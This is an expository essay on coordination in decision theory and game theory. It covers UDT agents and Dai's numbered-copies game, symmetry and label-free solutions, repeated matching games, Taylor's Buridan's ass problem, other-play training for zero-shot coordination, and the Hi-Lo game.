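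That isn't true of other games. In the variant where AB is worth 24 and BA is worth 20, the same two functions survive, and an agent with the second one gets 20 when it could have had 24. The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test. If we extend McAllister's conditions to two copies that receive different numbers and care only about their own payoffs, each copy has to treat the other's choice as fixed, so defecting always yields 1 more. Only mutual defection survives, although logical correlation was supposed to let such agents cooperate. The conditions don't have this effect when the copies have identical inputs, because interfering with the program's output on that input changes both copies' choices at once.

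Dai asked more generally whether the approach could extend to players with different preferences, and whether the same reasoning would give a good answer in the prisoner's dilemma. McAllister suspected that other problems would need something far subtler than his third condition, and said he wouldn't be surprised if that condition ruled out every winning UDT1 agent in some game.

### Can a builder choose what the agent believes?

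Nesov also asked which of the two surviving functions the agent will have, and why those two should be singled out if neither is better than the other. An M that assigned some probability to each outcome would reflect that neither has priority. Nesov didn't find certainty reasonable here, because McAllister himself couldn't say which conclusion was right, and the agent would be in the same position.

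McAllister answered from the point of view of the agent's builder. He said his conditions were only some of the criteria a builder might use. A builder who couldn't settle on a single function would never write an agent, but one who added enough criteria to do so would write an agent that wins. In this game, a lexicographic tie-breaking rule would be enough. McAllister asked whether Nesov thought it just as reasonable to require M(1, A, E) = 0.5.

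Choosing between the functions by dictionary order resembles the last step of UDT1.1. The first function produces the mapping AB and the second produces BA, so McAllister's builder faces the same tie that UDT1.1 leaves to the agent. Breaking the tie earlier guarantees that the copies agree, since both inherit the builder's choice, but that choice is just as arbitrary.

Nesov's main reply was that a builder doesn't choose whether the agent is certain. Mathematical intuition is a general algorithm that takes a world program, a possible history and a proposed output, and estimates how plausible the history is if the agent produces that output. The builder picks the algorithm but not its results in a particular game. With more resources, it would give different probabilities because it would analyze the problem better. To be certain of F, the algorithm would have to infer F from the statement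 of the problem, and Nesov didn't see how it could. He added that it might still have information that slightly favored one outcome, perhaps by enough to solve the coordination problem.

McAllister restated this as the view that a game and a given amount of computing power determine an ideal M, which a builder can't adjust by dictionary order. Nesov replied, "More or less." He saw no point in insisting on a single ideal, but he insisted that the criteria for choosing an M shouldn't be specific to one game. He thought McAllister was treating a science problem as an engineering problem. They eventually agreed that a solution within UDT1 would be a formal decision theory that would lead any builder who followed it to build an agent that wins.

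*UDT agents as deontologists* helps to explain why McAllister was so comfortable with the builder's point of view. He asks what an updateless agent could be thinking when it pays in Counterfactual Mugging. On the account he develops, the agent cares only whether its act maximises a function its builder fixed in advance. The probabilities in that function reflect what the builder knew and needn't be the agent's current beliefs. These probabilities are weights on whole world programs, whereas M concerns how a given program will run, so the post doesn't directly defend his choice of M. But someone who thinks of an agent's probabilities as part of its design will find it natural to design M as well.

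Dai's original description fits Nesov's reading better. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* he introduced mathematical intuition as a subroutine that lets the agent "form beliefs about the likely consequences of your choices". An agent that is certain of F only because its builder preferred F to G has no evidence for that belief, even though it turns out to be true. Dai also left the next step open, calling expected utility maximisation a placeholder until someone works out the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

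So McAllister showed that the definition of UDT1 permits winning agents, and that Dai's two symmetric cases don't cover all of them. He didn't show how an agent could come to have the right M by reasoning about the game.

### Even odds and a small tilt

Nesov's alternative is an M that expresses uncertainty. If each copy thinks the other is equally likely to return either letter, whatever it returns itself, all eight open entries of M are 1/2. These odds may accurately describe what the agent knows, but they don't help it choose. As in the coin-toss case, both letters are worth 10, and copies that break the tie alphabetically get 0.

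Now tilt the odds slightly towards F. Copy 1 thinks copy 2 will return B with probability 1/2 + e, where e is a small positive number, and copy 2 thinks copy 1 will return A with the same probability. Copy 1's values become

EU₁(A) = 20(½ + e) = 10 + 20e,

EU₁(B) = 20(½ − e) = 10 − 20e.

Copy 1 returns A. Copy 2 values B at 10 + 20e and A at 10 − 20e, so it returns B, and the copies win. With e = 0.01, the values are 10.2 and 9.8. The agent is only slightly more confident in one outcome than in the other, but it still gets the full 20.

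At e = 1/2, this M is McAllister's first function, and at e = −1/2 it is his second. Any value of e above zero leads to F, and any value below zero leads to G. His first condition, that M must be certain, therefore isn't needed for winning, since an agent does just as well when e is only slightly above or below zero.

However, both copies must lean towards the same history. If copy 1 leans towards F and copy 2 leans towards G, both return A, because each expects the other to return B. If the leans are reversed, both return B. If each copy chose its lean by a private coin toss, they would win half the time.

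A bias towards one letter doesn't work either. Suppose M makes A slightly more likely on any input, perhaps because programs that run through their options in alphabetical order tend to return it. Copy 1 then thinks copy 2 will probably return A, so it returns B. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns B. The bias has to favor "copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B" over the reverse, or the other way round, so it must connect the numbers with the letters.

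One way to make the copies agree would be to derive all of M from a single probability distribution over the four histories. This is close to what Dai reportedly wants. Soares recalls, in a remark on the LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory*, that Dai is holding out for an approach based on conditioning a logically uncertain distribution on the agent's act. Suppose both copies share such a distribution P. Copy 1 evaluates A by looking only at E and F, the histories in which it returns A, and finds the share of their probability that belongs to F:

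M(1, A, F) = P(F) / (P(E) + P(F)).

The other entries follow in the same way. If E and H are equally likely and F is more likely than G, each copy prefers its action in F. For example, with P(E) = P(H) = 0.25, P(F) = 0.26 and P(G) = 0.24, copy 1 values A at about 10.2 and B at about 9.8. Copy 2 has the same values with the letters swapped, so copy 1 picks A, copy 2 picks B, and they win.

A shared distribution doesn't guarantee this. Keep F at 0.26 and G at 0.24, but let E be 0.30 and H be 0.20, so that the distribution also favours the letter A:

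| | Value of A | Value of B | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1** | 9.3 | 10.9 | B |
| **Copy 2** | 8.9 | 11.3 | B |

They get 0, even though both know that F is more likely than G. Both copies choose their parts of F only if the ratio of P(F) to P(G) is greater than the ratio of the larger of P(E) and P(H) to the smaller. In the failed example, the first ratio is about 1.08 and the second is about 1.5. Nesov's small tilt can therefore solve the problem if it links the numbers to the letters more strongly than any general preference for a letter affects both copies.

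Nesov didn't say where such a tilt would come from, but he sketched a possible route in the same discussion. The two agents are equivalent apart from what they have observed, so a proof search inside M could use whole strategies as its assumptions, and each agent would then choose only its own action. That would put something like UDT1.1's search for a joint plan inside the mathematical intuition of UDT1. He promised details if the idea worked out. The search would still have to favour either AB or BA.

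### Does the uncertainty survive self-knowledge?

UDT1 agents have access to their own source code. A copy that starts with even odds on the other copy's choice can therefore work out that the other copy would also face a tie and return A, so its even odds were wrong. If both copies respond to this discovery, they alternate between A and B, as copies that try to predict each other do.

Suppose each copy repeats this check a fixed number of times, each time responding to what the other would have done one step earlier. Starting from even odds, both return A with no checks, B after one, A after two, and so on. If they do the same number of checks, they always match, so they lose. More computing power doesn't help an agent that uses it to run more of these checks, although Nesov reasonably expected mathematical intuition to improve with resources.

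If the copies instead lean slightly towards F, copy 1 thinks there is a 51% chance that copy 2 will return B. When it checks, it finds that copy 2 would return B, so it becomes certain and still chooses A. Copy 2 likewise confirms that copy 1 will return A.

| Starting belief of both copies | Outputs (copy 1, copy 2) | Utility | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either letter is equally likely | A, A | 0 | Belief refuted |
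| The other copy will probably return A | B, B | 0 | Belief refuted |
| F is slightly more likely than G | A, B | 20 | Belief confirmed |
| G is slightly more likely than F | B, A | 20 | Belief confirmed |

Nesov has a good case that the agent should begin uncertain, because the rules of the game don't determine whether F or G will happen. McAllister's two functions describe the beliefs that remain accurate once a deterministic agent has finished checking. Both can be right, since they describe different stages. Neither explains why the agent should initially lean towards F rather than G, and the check can't settle this because it would confirm either one.

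The repeated check can also break the symmetry if the program's number determines when it stops. If copy 1 checks once and copy 2 checks twice, copy 1 returns B, copy 2 returns A, and they win. But "check as many times as your number" is another rule that treats 1 and 2 differently, and if each copy checked one time fewer, the result would be F instead.

Full self-knowledge also makes M(1, B, H) hard to interpret. If copy 1 has proved that it returns A, then M(1, B, H) is a probability under the supposition that a fixed program returns something it provably doesn't return. Philosophers call a supposition of something logically impossible a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs an account of such suppositions. They discuss one approach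 based on graphical models and another based on searching for proofs.

McAllister's third condition gives a simple answer to this question, which is to change one output, hold the others fixed, and see what happens. Functional decision theory leaves the question open. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is an ordinary possibility, since some agents do choose A.

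Schwarz's version would avoid the contradiction in Dai's game, but it wouldn't select an outcome. Supposing that I am the kind of agent who returns A on input 1 doesn't settle what I return on input 2, because some agents of that kind return A there and others return B. To compare A with B, copy 1 would still need to know how common each sort is, and those proportions would raise the same questions as the probabilities in M.

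### Uncertain beliefs and random actions

An agent can be uncertain what will happen without acting at random. For example, the tilted agent with e = 0.01 is very unsure of the outcome before it checks, but copy 1 returns A every time.

Suppose instead that the copies acted as hesitantly as they believed. Copy 1 would return A with probability 0.51, and copy 2 would independently return B with probability 0.51. They would succeed with probability

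0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002,

for an expected utility of about 10.004 out of a possible 20. Choosing the better option outright turns a 1% lean into certain success, while randomising in proportion to the lean wastes almost all of it.

Even odds don't recommend a coin toss either. Given those beliefs, A is worth 10, B is worth 10, and so is any random mixture of the two. UDT1 is indifferent between them. Yet a program that breaks the tie with a private fair coin averages 10, and one that breaks it alphabetically gets 0. UDT1's calculation doesn't reveal the difference because it compares acts against a fixed estimate of the other copy, and changing the program's tie-breaking rule changes what both copies do. To see the difference, one has to compare the rules themselves:

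| Rule in both copies | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Return the first letter | 0 |
| Toss a private fair coin | 10 |
| Number 1 takes A, number 2 takes B | 20 |

The coin also makes a belief in even odds accurate. If the other copy is going to toss one, reasoning about its source code cannot show which letter it will return, so the check that refuted this belief in the deterministic agent does not refute it here. McAllister's first condition excludes this case because it requires certainty about each outcome. Randomising is a poor plan in Dai's game, but it can be the best one when players have nothing like the copies' numbers to tell their roles or options apart.

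## Matching on options that nothing distinguishes

Dai's numbered copies could agree on a plan because they had different numbers. Suppose instead that two players face n levers, and each pulls one without communicating. If they pull the same lever, each gets 1; otherwise, both get 0. The game has n equally good pure Nash equilibria, one for each lever.

As in the tied restaurant game, exact copies that follow a deterministic rule choose the same lever if they receive the same list of levers. They can fail to match if their lists differ. Suppose each copy sees the n levers in its own random order and numbers them from 1 to n. Both copies then receive the same list of numbers, so both return the same number, say 1. But the two lists start with the same lever only with probability 1/n.

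UDT1.1 can't improve on this. The copies have the same input, so choosing a whole mapping amounts to choosing one number, and every number gives each copy an expected payoff of 1/n. Logical correlation guarantees only that the copies output the same number. That number can refer to different levers for different copies, and the levers they pull are statistically independent.

### Solutions that ignore names

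Game theorists often require that a solution not depend on how the options are named. Let p(a) be the probability that a solution assigns to option a, and let π be a relabelling of the options that leaves the payoffs unchanged. The requirement is that

p(π(a)) = p(a)

for every option a and every such π. In the lever game, any relabelling that applies to both players leaves the payoffs unchanged, and for any two levers there is a relabelling that swaps them. All n levers must therefore have the same probability, 1/n. If the players choose independently, they meet at any particular lever with probability 1/n², so they match with probability n × 1/n² = 1/n.

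If the players share labels, choosing uniformly at random is the worst mixed strategy they could both use. Two players who each pull lever a with probability p(a) match with probability Σ p(a)², which is smallest when all the levers are equally likely. With two levers, players who both pull the left one with probability 0.6 match 52% of the time, rather than 50%. But if each player's idea of "left" is random, favoring it doesn't help them match. Ignoring names therefore lowers their chance of matching only when they have labels in common and could use them, but it can then lower it a lot.

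Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, propose criteria that select a single equilibrium in any noncooperative game. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this solution is invariant under isomorphisms, so if two games differ only in their labels, the theory selects corresponding equilibria in both.

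In the lever game, this rules out every pure equilibrium. Swapping levers 1 and 2 leaves the game unchanged but turns "both pull lever 1" into "both pull lever 2", so a theory that selected either would have to select both. The same argument rules out equilibria in which the players randomise over only some of the levers. In the only remaining equilibrium, both players pull each lever with probability 1/n. It has the lowest payoff of any equilibrium in the game, but it is the only one that players could single out without using the levers' names.

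Renaming one player's options turns Dai's game into the lever game with two levers, so a solution that ignores names must treat the two games alike. This supports Nesov's view that the difference between them shouldn't matter, but it also means that players using such a solution succeed only half the time in either game. Dai's solution, "number 1 takes A and number 2 takes B", relies on the players' numbers and the options' letters.

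### How repeated play breaks the symmetry

If the players meet again and can see what happened before, they can use the past to tell the levers apart. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, study what players with identical preferences should do in such games. They require each player to treat actions alike until something distinguishes them, and players in indistinguishable positions to follow the same strategy. They call strategy pairs that meet these conditions attainable, and assume the players use the best attainable pair. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, set out the resulting rules for two and three options.

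With two levers, each player starts by tossing a private coin to choose one. If they choose the same lever, that shared choice distinguishes it from the other, so they can keep pulling it and match from then on.

If they don't match, they have learned nothing that helps them match next time. They have pulled different levers, so they'll match on the next try only if exactly one of them switches. Without numbers to tell the players apart, nothing determines which of them should switch. This is Dai's game again, with "stay" and "switch" in place of A and B, so both players have to toss their coins again.

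A third lever solves this problem. Each player again picks a lever at random in the first round, and they match with probability 1/3. If they don't match, there is exactly one lever that neither pulled. Both can identify it without a name, so both pull it in the second round and every round after that.

| Chance of having matched by | Two levers | Three levers |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
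| Round 2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 7/8 | 1 |

Let δ be the value of a payoff one round from now as a fraction of its value now. The players expect to get 1/(2 − δ) of what they would get by matching in every round if there are two levers, and (1 + 2δ)/3 of it if there are three. If δ = 0.9, these fractions are about 0.91 and 0.93. The players prefer three levers to two whenever δ is between 1/2 and 1, even though the extra lever makes them less likely to match in the first round.

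Deterministic copies need the third lever even more. Suppose there are two levers and the copies' labels are reversed. Both return 1 and miss. Each copy then sees, in its own labels, that it pulled 1 and the other pulled 2. Their inputs are still identical, so they return the same number again and miss in every round. Private coin flips would soon break this pattern. With three levers, the copies don't need coins, because if both follow a rule to pull the unused lever, they pull the same one.

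### Continuing after a match

With two levers, the players face another problem once they have matched. They can both repeat their choices or both switch, since the other lever is now unique too. Alternating works just as well as staying with one lever. Goyal and Janssen point out that if one player repeats and the other alternates, they fail to match in the next round.

This can't happen with three levers. After the players match on one, nothing distinguishes the other two, so they risk a miss if they switch. The same is true if they miss in the first round and then meet at the unused lever. Each player pulled one of the other two levers first, but the players' positions are interchangeable, so they have no common reason to prefer either lever. Repeating the matched lever is the only plan that is sure to keep them together.

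Goyal and Janssen consider a player who looks for the pair of strategies that is best for both and then does their own part. This works when there is a single best attainable pair, as there is with three options, or with five if the players discount the future heavily. With two, four, or six or more options, several pairs are equally good, and players of good will can each do their part in a different pair. According to Goyal and Janssen, Haller and Crawford avoid this problem only by assuming that the players choose the pair together. If the players choose separately, they need a prior convention, such as "repeat what worked".

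Even "repeat" can be ambiguous. Goyal and Janssen adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which one player calls the two actions TOP and BOTTOM and the other calls them TOTTOM and BOP. TOTTOM means TOP up to a certain time and BOTTOM afterwards, while BOP means the reverse. If the players match just before the changeover and both repeat "the same" action, they fail to match, and each can accuse the other of having switched. Haller and Crawford had in mind only players whose labels don't correspond, not players who disagree about what stays the same over time. But the example shows that players need some shared idea of which patterns continue if they are to use past play to coordinate.

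Beliefs about the other player raise a similar problem. Goyal and Janssen discuss a result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that players who start with a prior over each other's strategies and update it by Bayes' rule eventually learn to predict each other, if their priors don't rule out what actually happens. Suppose your partner always pulls the right lever. If you give "always right" any positive probability, you eventually become almost certain that they'll pull it again. But if you are sure that they'll switch to the left lever at some point and stay there, you can expect the switch in every round, however often they have pulled the right one, and keep pulling the left lever yourself. Goyal and Janssen conclude that suitable priors already contain a kind of convention. Even with such priors, the players may alternate, or randomise forever, instead of settling on one lever.

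Blume and Gneezy (2000), in *An experimental investigation of optimal learning in coordination games*, found evidence of optimal learning when they limited both the reasoning required and the information players had. Irrelevant information and harder tasks hindered learning, and players did not always use the optimal strategy even when it was unique. So a uniquely best plan helps only if people can find it and expect others to find it too.

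For games beyond simple matching, players may also need a better test of which options are alike. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) argue that comparing options in pairs, as Haller and Crawford do, is often enough for two-player matching games but not in general. One reason is that two options may be interchangeable only if the players also swap positions, which comparing the options alone doesn't reveal. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics instead use symmetries of the whole game, building on the work of John Nash and of Harsanyi and Selten.

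### What players can solve by reason alone

In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) study games in which everyone wins or everyone loses. They ask which of these games players can win for certain in a single round without agreeing on anything beforehand. The players know the structure of the game and share the aim of winning, but may have nothing else in common. Their reasoning cannot depend on the names of the players or options.

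It is hard to dispute that a player should choose an option that is sure to win if there is one, and shouldn't choose an option that can't win if another can. A more demanding principle is to drop an option if another wins in all the same cases and at least one more. If the players expect each other to reason this way, they can apply this principle repeatedly, as the following game shows.

| | A | B | C |
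|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Win | Lose | Lose |
| **B** | Win | Win | Lose |
| **C** | Lose | Win | Win |

The row player drops A because B wins against both A and B. The column player drops C because it wins only against C, while B wins against both B and C. In the game that remains, B is better than C for the row player and better than A for the column player, so both choose B and win.

Other principles use symmetry. Suppose player 1 has three options and player 2 has five. Player 1's option A wins only if player 2 also chooses A. Option B wins with two of player 2's other options, and option C wins with the remaining two. B and C are interchangeable, so player 1 has no reason to choose one over the other, and player 2 can't tell which to prepare for. Both should therefore choose A. This argument depends on both players avoiding choices they can't coordinate. If player 2 instead picked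 at random, player 1 would do better with B or C, which would each win with probability 2/5, compared with 1/5 for A.

Goranko and colleagues turn this idea into a test. A winning combination has a "bad symmetry" if it can become a losing one when each player may switch to any of their own options that is structurally equivalent to one in the combination. If every winning combination has a bad symmetry, no principle that ignores names can guarantee a win.

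The game with two equal levers fails this test. "Both pull the left lever" wins, but the right lever is equivalent to the left one, so the substitutions include one player pulling left while the other pulls right, which loses. The same is true of "both pull the right lever". Goranko and colleagues give the two-lever game as the simplest nontrivial game that such principles can't solve. Games with more than two equal levers fail the test too.

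They also prove that one rule can solve every game that passes the test. Each player writes the game as a string of binary digits under every possible ordering of its players and options, and takes the string that represents the smallest number. The player then picks out the first winning combination in that string that has no bad symmetry. Because the rule covers every ordering, it doesn't depend on the original names. But the aim of winning gives players no reason to use this rule instead of one that takes the largest number. Goranko and colleagues call arbitrary rules of this kind structural conventions. Players would have to agree on such a rule beforehand, even though it doesn't depend on names.

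Reason and convention are often hard to tell apart. Imagine that two friends can meet at a park or at either of two cafés that face each other. They'll meet if both go to the park or both go to a café, even different cafés. Someone who expects the other to choose at random should go to a café, which succeeds with probability 2/3. Someone could instead choose the park because it is the simplest option and the only unique one. Goranko and colleagues discuss both lines of reasoning and note that players who follow different ones fail in a game with this structure. They doubt that either is purely rational.

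### Buridan's ass

So far the payoffs have been exactly equal. Even if one option is slightly better, players who can't see the payoffs exactly can still fail to coordinate. Jessica Taylor's post *Buridan's ass in coordination games* takes its title from the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay.

In Taylor's game, both players get 1 if they both choose X, and u if they both choose Y, where u is between 0 and 2. They get nothing if they choose differently. They can agree on a plan before learning u but can't communicate afterwards. If both see u exactly, they can always get the best payoff by choosing Y when u is at least 1 and X otherwise.

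Now suppose each player sees a slightly different number, drawn independently from between u − ε and u + ε, where ε is small. If u is exactly 1, each player sees a number below 1 half the time. Under the same plan, they choose differently half the time, so their expected payoff is only 1/2.

Moving the threshold moves the problem to another value of u. In fact, no plan can guarantee more than max(1, u) − 1/2 for every u if the players choose independently given what they see. Let q(u) be player 1's overall probability of choosing Y when the true payoff is u. A small change in u changes the distribution of player 1's observations only slightly, so q has no jumps. There are three cases:

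- If q(0) is at least 1/2, player 1 chooses Y at least half the time when Y is worth nothing. The players get at most 1/2 when u = 0.
- If q(2) is at most 1/2, player 1 chooses X at least half the time when Y is worth 2. The players get at most 3/2 when u = 2.
- Otherwise q rises from below 1/2 to above 1/2, and must equal 1/2 at some u in between. Whatever player 2 does, the players then match exactly half the time, so they get at most half of max(1, u).

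In each case the players fall at least 1/2 short of the best possible payoff for some u. The argument requires only a probability that varies continuously with u, so the same problem arises without noise if a player's policy is continuous.

Shared randomness solves this problem. Suppose that after seeing their numbers, the players also see a public random threshold between 1 and 1.02, and each chooses Y if their own number is at least as high as the threshold. If ε is 0.0001, the players' numbers are at most 0.0002 apart. They disagree only if the threshold falls between their numbers, which happens at most 1% of the time. When they agree on the worse option, they lose very little, because the threshold is close to 1. For every value of u, their expected payoff is within about 0.03 of the best payoff.

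Each player's probability of choosing Y still varies smoothly with u. At some value of u, each player chooses Y half the time, but now they nearly always make the same choice. Taylor extends this to any game in which all players have the same payoffs and see slightly different versions of them. Each player gives every joint plan a probability that rises with its apparent payoff, then uses a public random number to pick a plan from that distribution. The players' distributions are so similar that they usually pick the same plan, and their expected loss approaches zero as the noise does.

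Some readers asked why the players couldn't agree on a threshold in advance. They could, but any fixed threshold would work badly for some u. The guarantee for every u requires u to be independent of the random threshold. If an adversary sees the threshold before choosing u, the players can again fail half the time. One commenter concluded that the benefit comes from sharing information that an adversary lacks, whether or not it is random.

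Bayesian players, who have a prior over u and care about their average payoff, don't need randomness. Suppose they think every value of u from 0 to 2 is equally likely, and ε is again 0.0001. With a fixed threshold of 1, they can disagree only if u is within 0.0001 of it, which happens once in 10,000 games, so their average loss is tiny. A random threshold can't do better on average than the best fixed one, because it is a mixture of fixed thresholds.

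The choice between the two approaches depends on how much one trusts the prior. Taylor compares the choice to sorting a list with an algorithm that picks comparison points at random. An algorithm designed for a known distribution of lists works better if that distribution is right, but the random one has a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution. Another commenter pointed out that the true prior is usually too hard to specify, so even a Bayesian might want such a guarantee.

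Shared randomness solves Taylor's problem because both players know which option is X. A shared random number helps only if the players already label the options the same way. If they number ten levers in different orders, a public announcement of "seven" wouldn't help, since it could send them to different levers. A light that came on above one lever would work, because both players could identify that lever without using their numbering.

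### Other-play and the odd lever

Researchers who train artificial agents have run into the same problem. In self-play, a program learns a game by controlling all the players and adjusting their strategies to get higher rewards. In a cooperative game, it may learn arbitrary conventions that work only between agents trained together, so two separately trained programs may each play perfectly with themselves but fail with each other. Zero-shot coordination aims to train agents separately so that they cooperate the first time they meet.

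An earlier approach to this kind of problem came from engineering. Zhao, in *Coordination Issues in Cooperative Decentralized Decision Problems*, proposed a selection rule for symmetric games that reward players for acting alike, on the principle that it makes no arbitrary decisions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, build a similar idea into training. Their method, other-play, keeps relabelling the partner's options at random, using only relabellings that leave the game unchanged. An agent can't rely on a convention such as "pull the third lever", because the partner's third lever keeps changing. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and J is their expected reward, other-play maximises

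J_OP(π) = E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a random relabelling.

The main example is a game with ten levers. If all ten pay 1 when both players pull the same one, strangers can do no better than choose at random and get 0.1 on average. If one lever pays only 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1, players who choose at random among the nine get 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one they can both identify without labels, and they get 0.9 if they both pull it.

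Mixing doesn't help. If both players pull the odd lever with probability p and otherwise choose at random among the other nine, they expect

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

This expression is highest at either p = 0 or p = 1, and p = 1 gives 0.9 while p = 0 gives only 1/9. The odd lever would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.2, because any payoff above 1/9 is enough. Making one lever worse therefore raises the players' best expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.9.

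Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game with both methods, using 30 random seeds for each. Self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Other-play agents chose the odd lever and earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

They then tried the card game Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can communicate only through limited hints. The highest score is 25. Swapping the card colours leaves the rules unchanged, so other-play shuffled the colours. The researchers added other-play to a self-play method called SAD and to a version of SAD with the extra task of predicting whether cards were playable. These are the average scores.

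| Training method | With its training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with extra task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved scores with separately trained partners and barely lowered them with the original partner. The extra task alone also helped a lot, so training can reduce arbitrary conventions without using symmetries directly. In a small test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

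Other-play requires knowing a game's symmetries in advance. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a study of coordination in a cooperative cooking game, notes that the symmetries depend on the kitchen's layout, so no single set works for the whole game. Swapping up and down may leave one kitchen unchanged but not another.

### When other-play has ties of its own

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best method that separate designers could all adopt. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in this argument: it assumes that only one policy maximises the other-play objective. Their counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players get 1 if they choose the same lever and −1 if they don't. Each player sees the other's first choice before the second round.

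Both players begin at random. If they miss, they choose at random again. If they match, they can both repeat their actions or both switch, the same choice that Haller and Crawford's players face. Either plan gives an expected total of 0.5, because the first round averages 0 and the players have a 1/2 chance of matching in it, which lets them secure 1 in the second. Both plans maximise the other-play objective. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they miss in the second round whenever they match in the first, and their expected total is −0.5.

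Separate training runs produced both policies. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like these, as well as imperfect training, may explain why other-play agents in Hanabi scored about eight points less with separately trained partners than with partners from the same run.

Their remedy is a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several other-play policies, scores them with a neural network that has fixed random weights, and keeps the one with the highest score. The scoring does not depend on labels. Every designer uses the same network, so they tend to choose compatible policies. Treutlein and colleagues prove that ideal other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in their formal version of the problem, which they call label-free coordination. In experiments that chose among up to 32 policies, the method came close to the best possible score with separately trained partners.

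They don't regard this as a satisfactory solution. A random network is an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was meant to work without one. Removing the names of levers and colours doesn't prevent designers from agreeing on something else just as arbitrary, and the label-free problem even rewards them for doing so.

In another of their examples, the players are distinguishable but have no good reason to use the difference. For two rounds, they try to match on either of two good levers. In a third round, only the first player has a further task, which makes the players distinguishable. If they fail to match in the first round, they can guarantee a match in the second by having one player switch levers and the other stay. Other-play learns to assign the switch to a particular player, but the third-round task gives no reason to choose that player over the other. Treutlein and colleagues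 think it would be more sensible for both players to choose at random again, although that would score lower on the label-free objective.

They propose allowing designers to share general ideas about learning but not code, parameters or random seeds, and accept that the boundary is vague. A preference for simple policies might count as a general idea, and they suggest it could favour repeating over switching in the two-round game. Designers would still have to measure simplicity in similar ways for this to help their agents match.

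## When one equilibrium is better for everyone

In the lever games, players can fail because no match is better than another. Jessica Taylor uses a small game to show that this trouble can persist even when one outcome is best for everyone. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating.

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

This is the original restaurant game with every payoff multiplied by five. Game theorists call games of this form Hi-Lo, a name that comes from the economist Michael Bacharach.

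Like the restaurant game, this game has three equilibria: both players choose high, both choose low, or both randomize. If the other player chooses high with probability p, the expected payoff is 10p from choosing high and 5(1 − p) from choosing low. These are equal when p = 1/3, so in the mixed equilibrium each player chooses high with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 10/3.

### Why best replies go in a circle

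High is the best reply if p is above 1/3, so a player looking for the best reply needs to know whether p is above that threshold. That depends on the other player, who needs to know the same thing about the first. Common knowledge that both are rational doesn't settle it, because low is the best reply to low. I can choose low because I expect you to choose low, and expect this because I think you expect low from me, and so on without end.

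Gold and Colman call this a vicious circle in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (2018). They find it striking because almost everyone who plays such games in experiments chooses high, and most people think high is obviously the rational choice.

Gold and Colman reject an argument for choosing high that treats the other player's choice as a coin toss, which makes high worth 5 and low 2.5. If the argument were sound, the other player would use it too and would certainly choose high, which contradicts the even odds it assumes. In Dai's game, a check of this kind overturned both the agent's belief and its choice, but here it overturns only the belief, since high looks even better once you know that the other player will choose it.

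But the result depends on where the players start. If both begin with p = 0.3, high is worth 3 and low is worth 3.5, so both choose low. When they check, each finds the other will choose low, which confirms the choice just as firmly. To reach high by best-reply reasoning, the players need an independent reason to start with p above 1/3.

### Reasoning from symmetry

Exact copies with identical inputs don't have this problem, because they can only match. The agent compares 10 with 5 and chooses high.

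The copies needn't be exact. Suppose the agent thinks the other player will match its choice with probability q, whichever option it takes. Choosing high is then worth 10q and choosing low is worth 5q, so high is better whenever q is above zero. The same assumption produced a tie in Dai's game. Here, the result depends on a match being as likely on high as on low. An agent that is certain its partner would match low should choose high only if the chance of a match on high is above 1/2.

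Gold and Colman object to this kind of reasoning. They accept that "social projection", psychologists' term for people's tendency to expect others to act as they do, may explain why people choose high. But they argue that it doesn't make the choice rational, because it mistakes correlation for causation.

This is the old dispute about copies in the prisoner's dilemma, and a functional decision theorist would answer it the same way. The objection is stronger when the players are two human strangers, who have only a general resemblance to rely on. But the dispute matters less here than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a causal reasoner who expects a copy to cooperate still wants to defect. In this game, anyone who expects the other player to choose "high" wants to choose it too.

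Taylor raises another difficulty. The argument becomes much less clear when the players aren't symmetric. Suppose both-high pays 10 to player 1 and 20 to player 2, while both-low still pays 5 to each. Both players still prefer both-high, but swapping them now changes the game, so Hofstadter's rule no longer applies. Player 1 needs p to be above 1/3 to choose high, while player 2 needs it to be above only 1/5. They could still reason that they face the same kind of problem, but this relies on a looser idea of sameness than the one that makes copies match.

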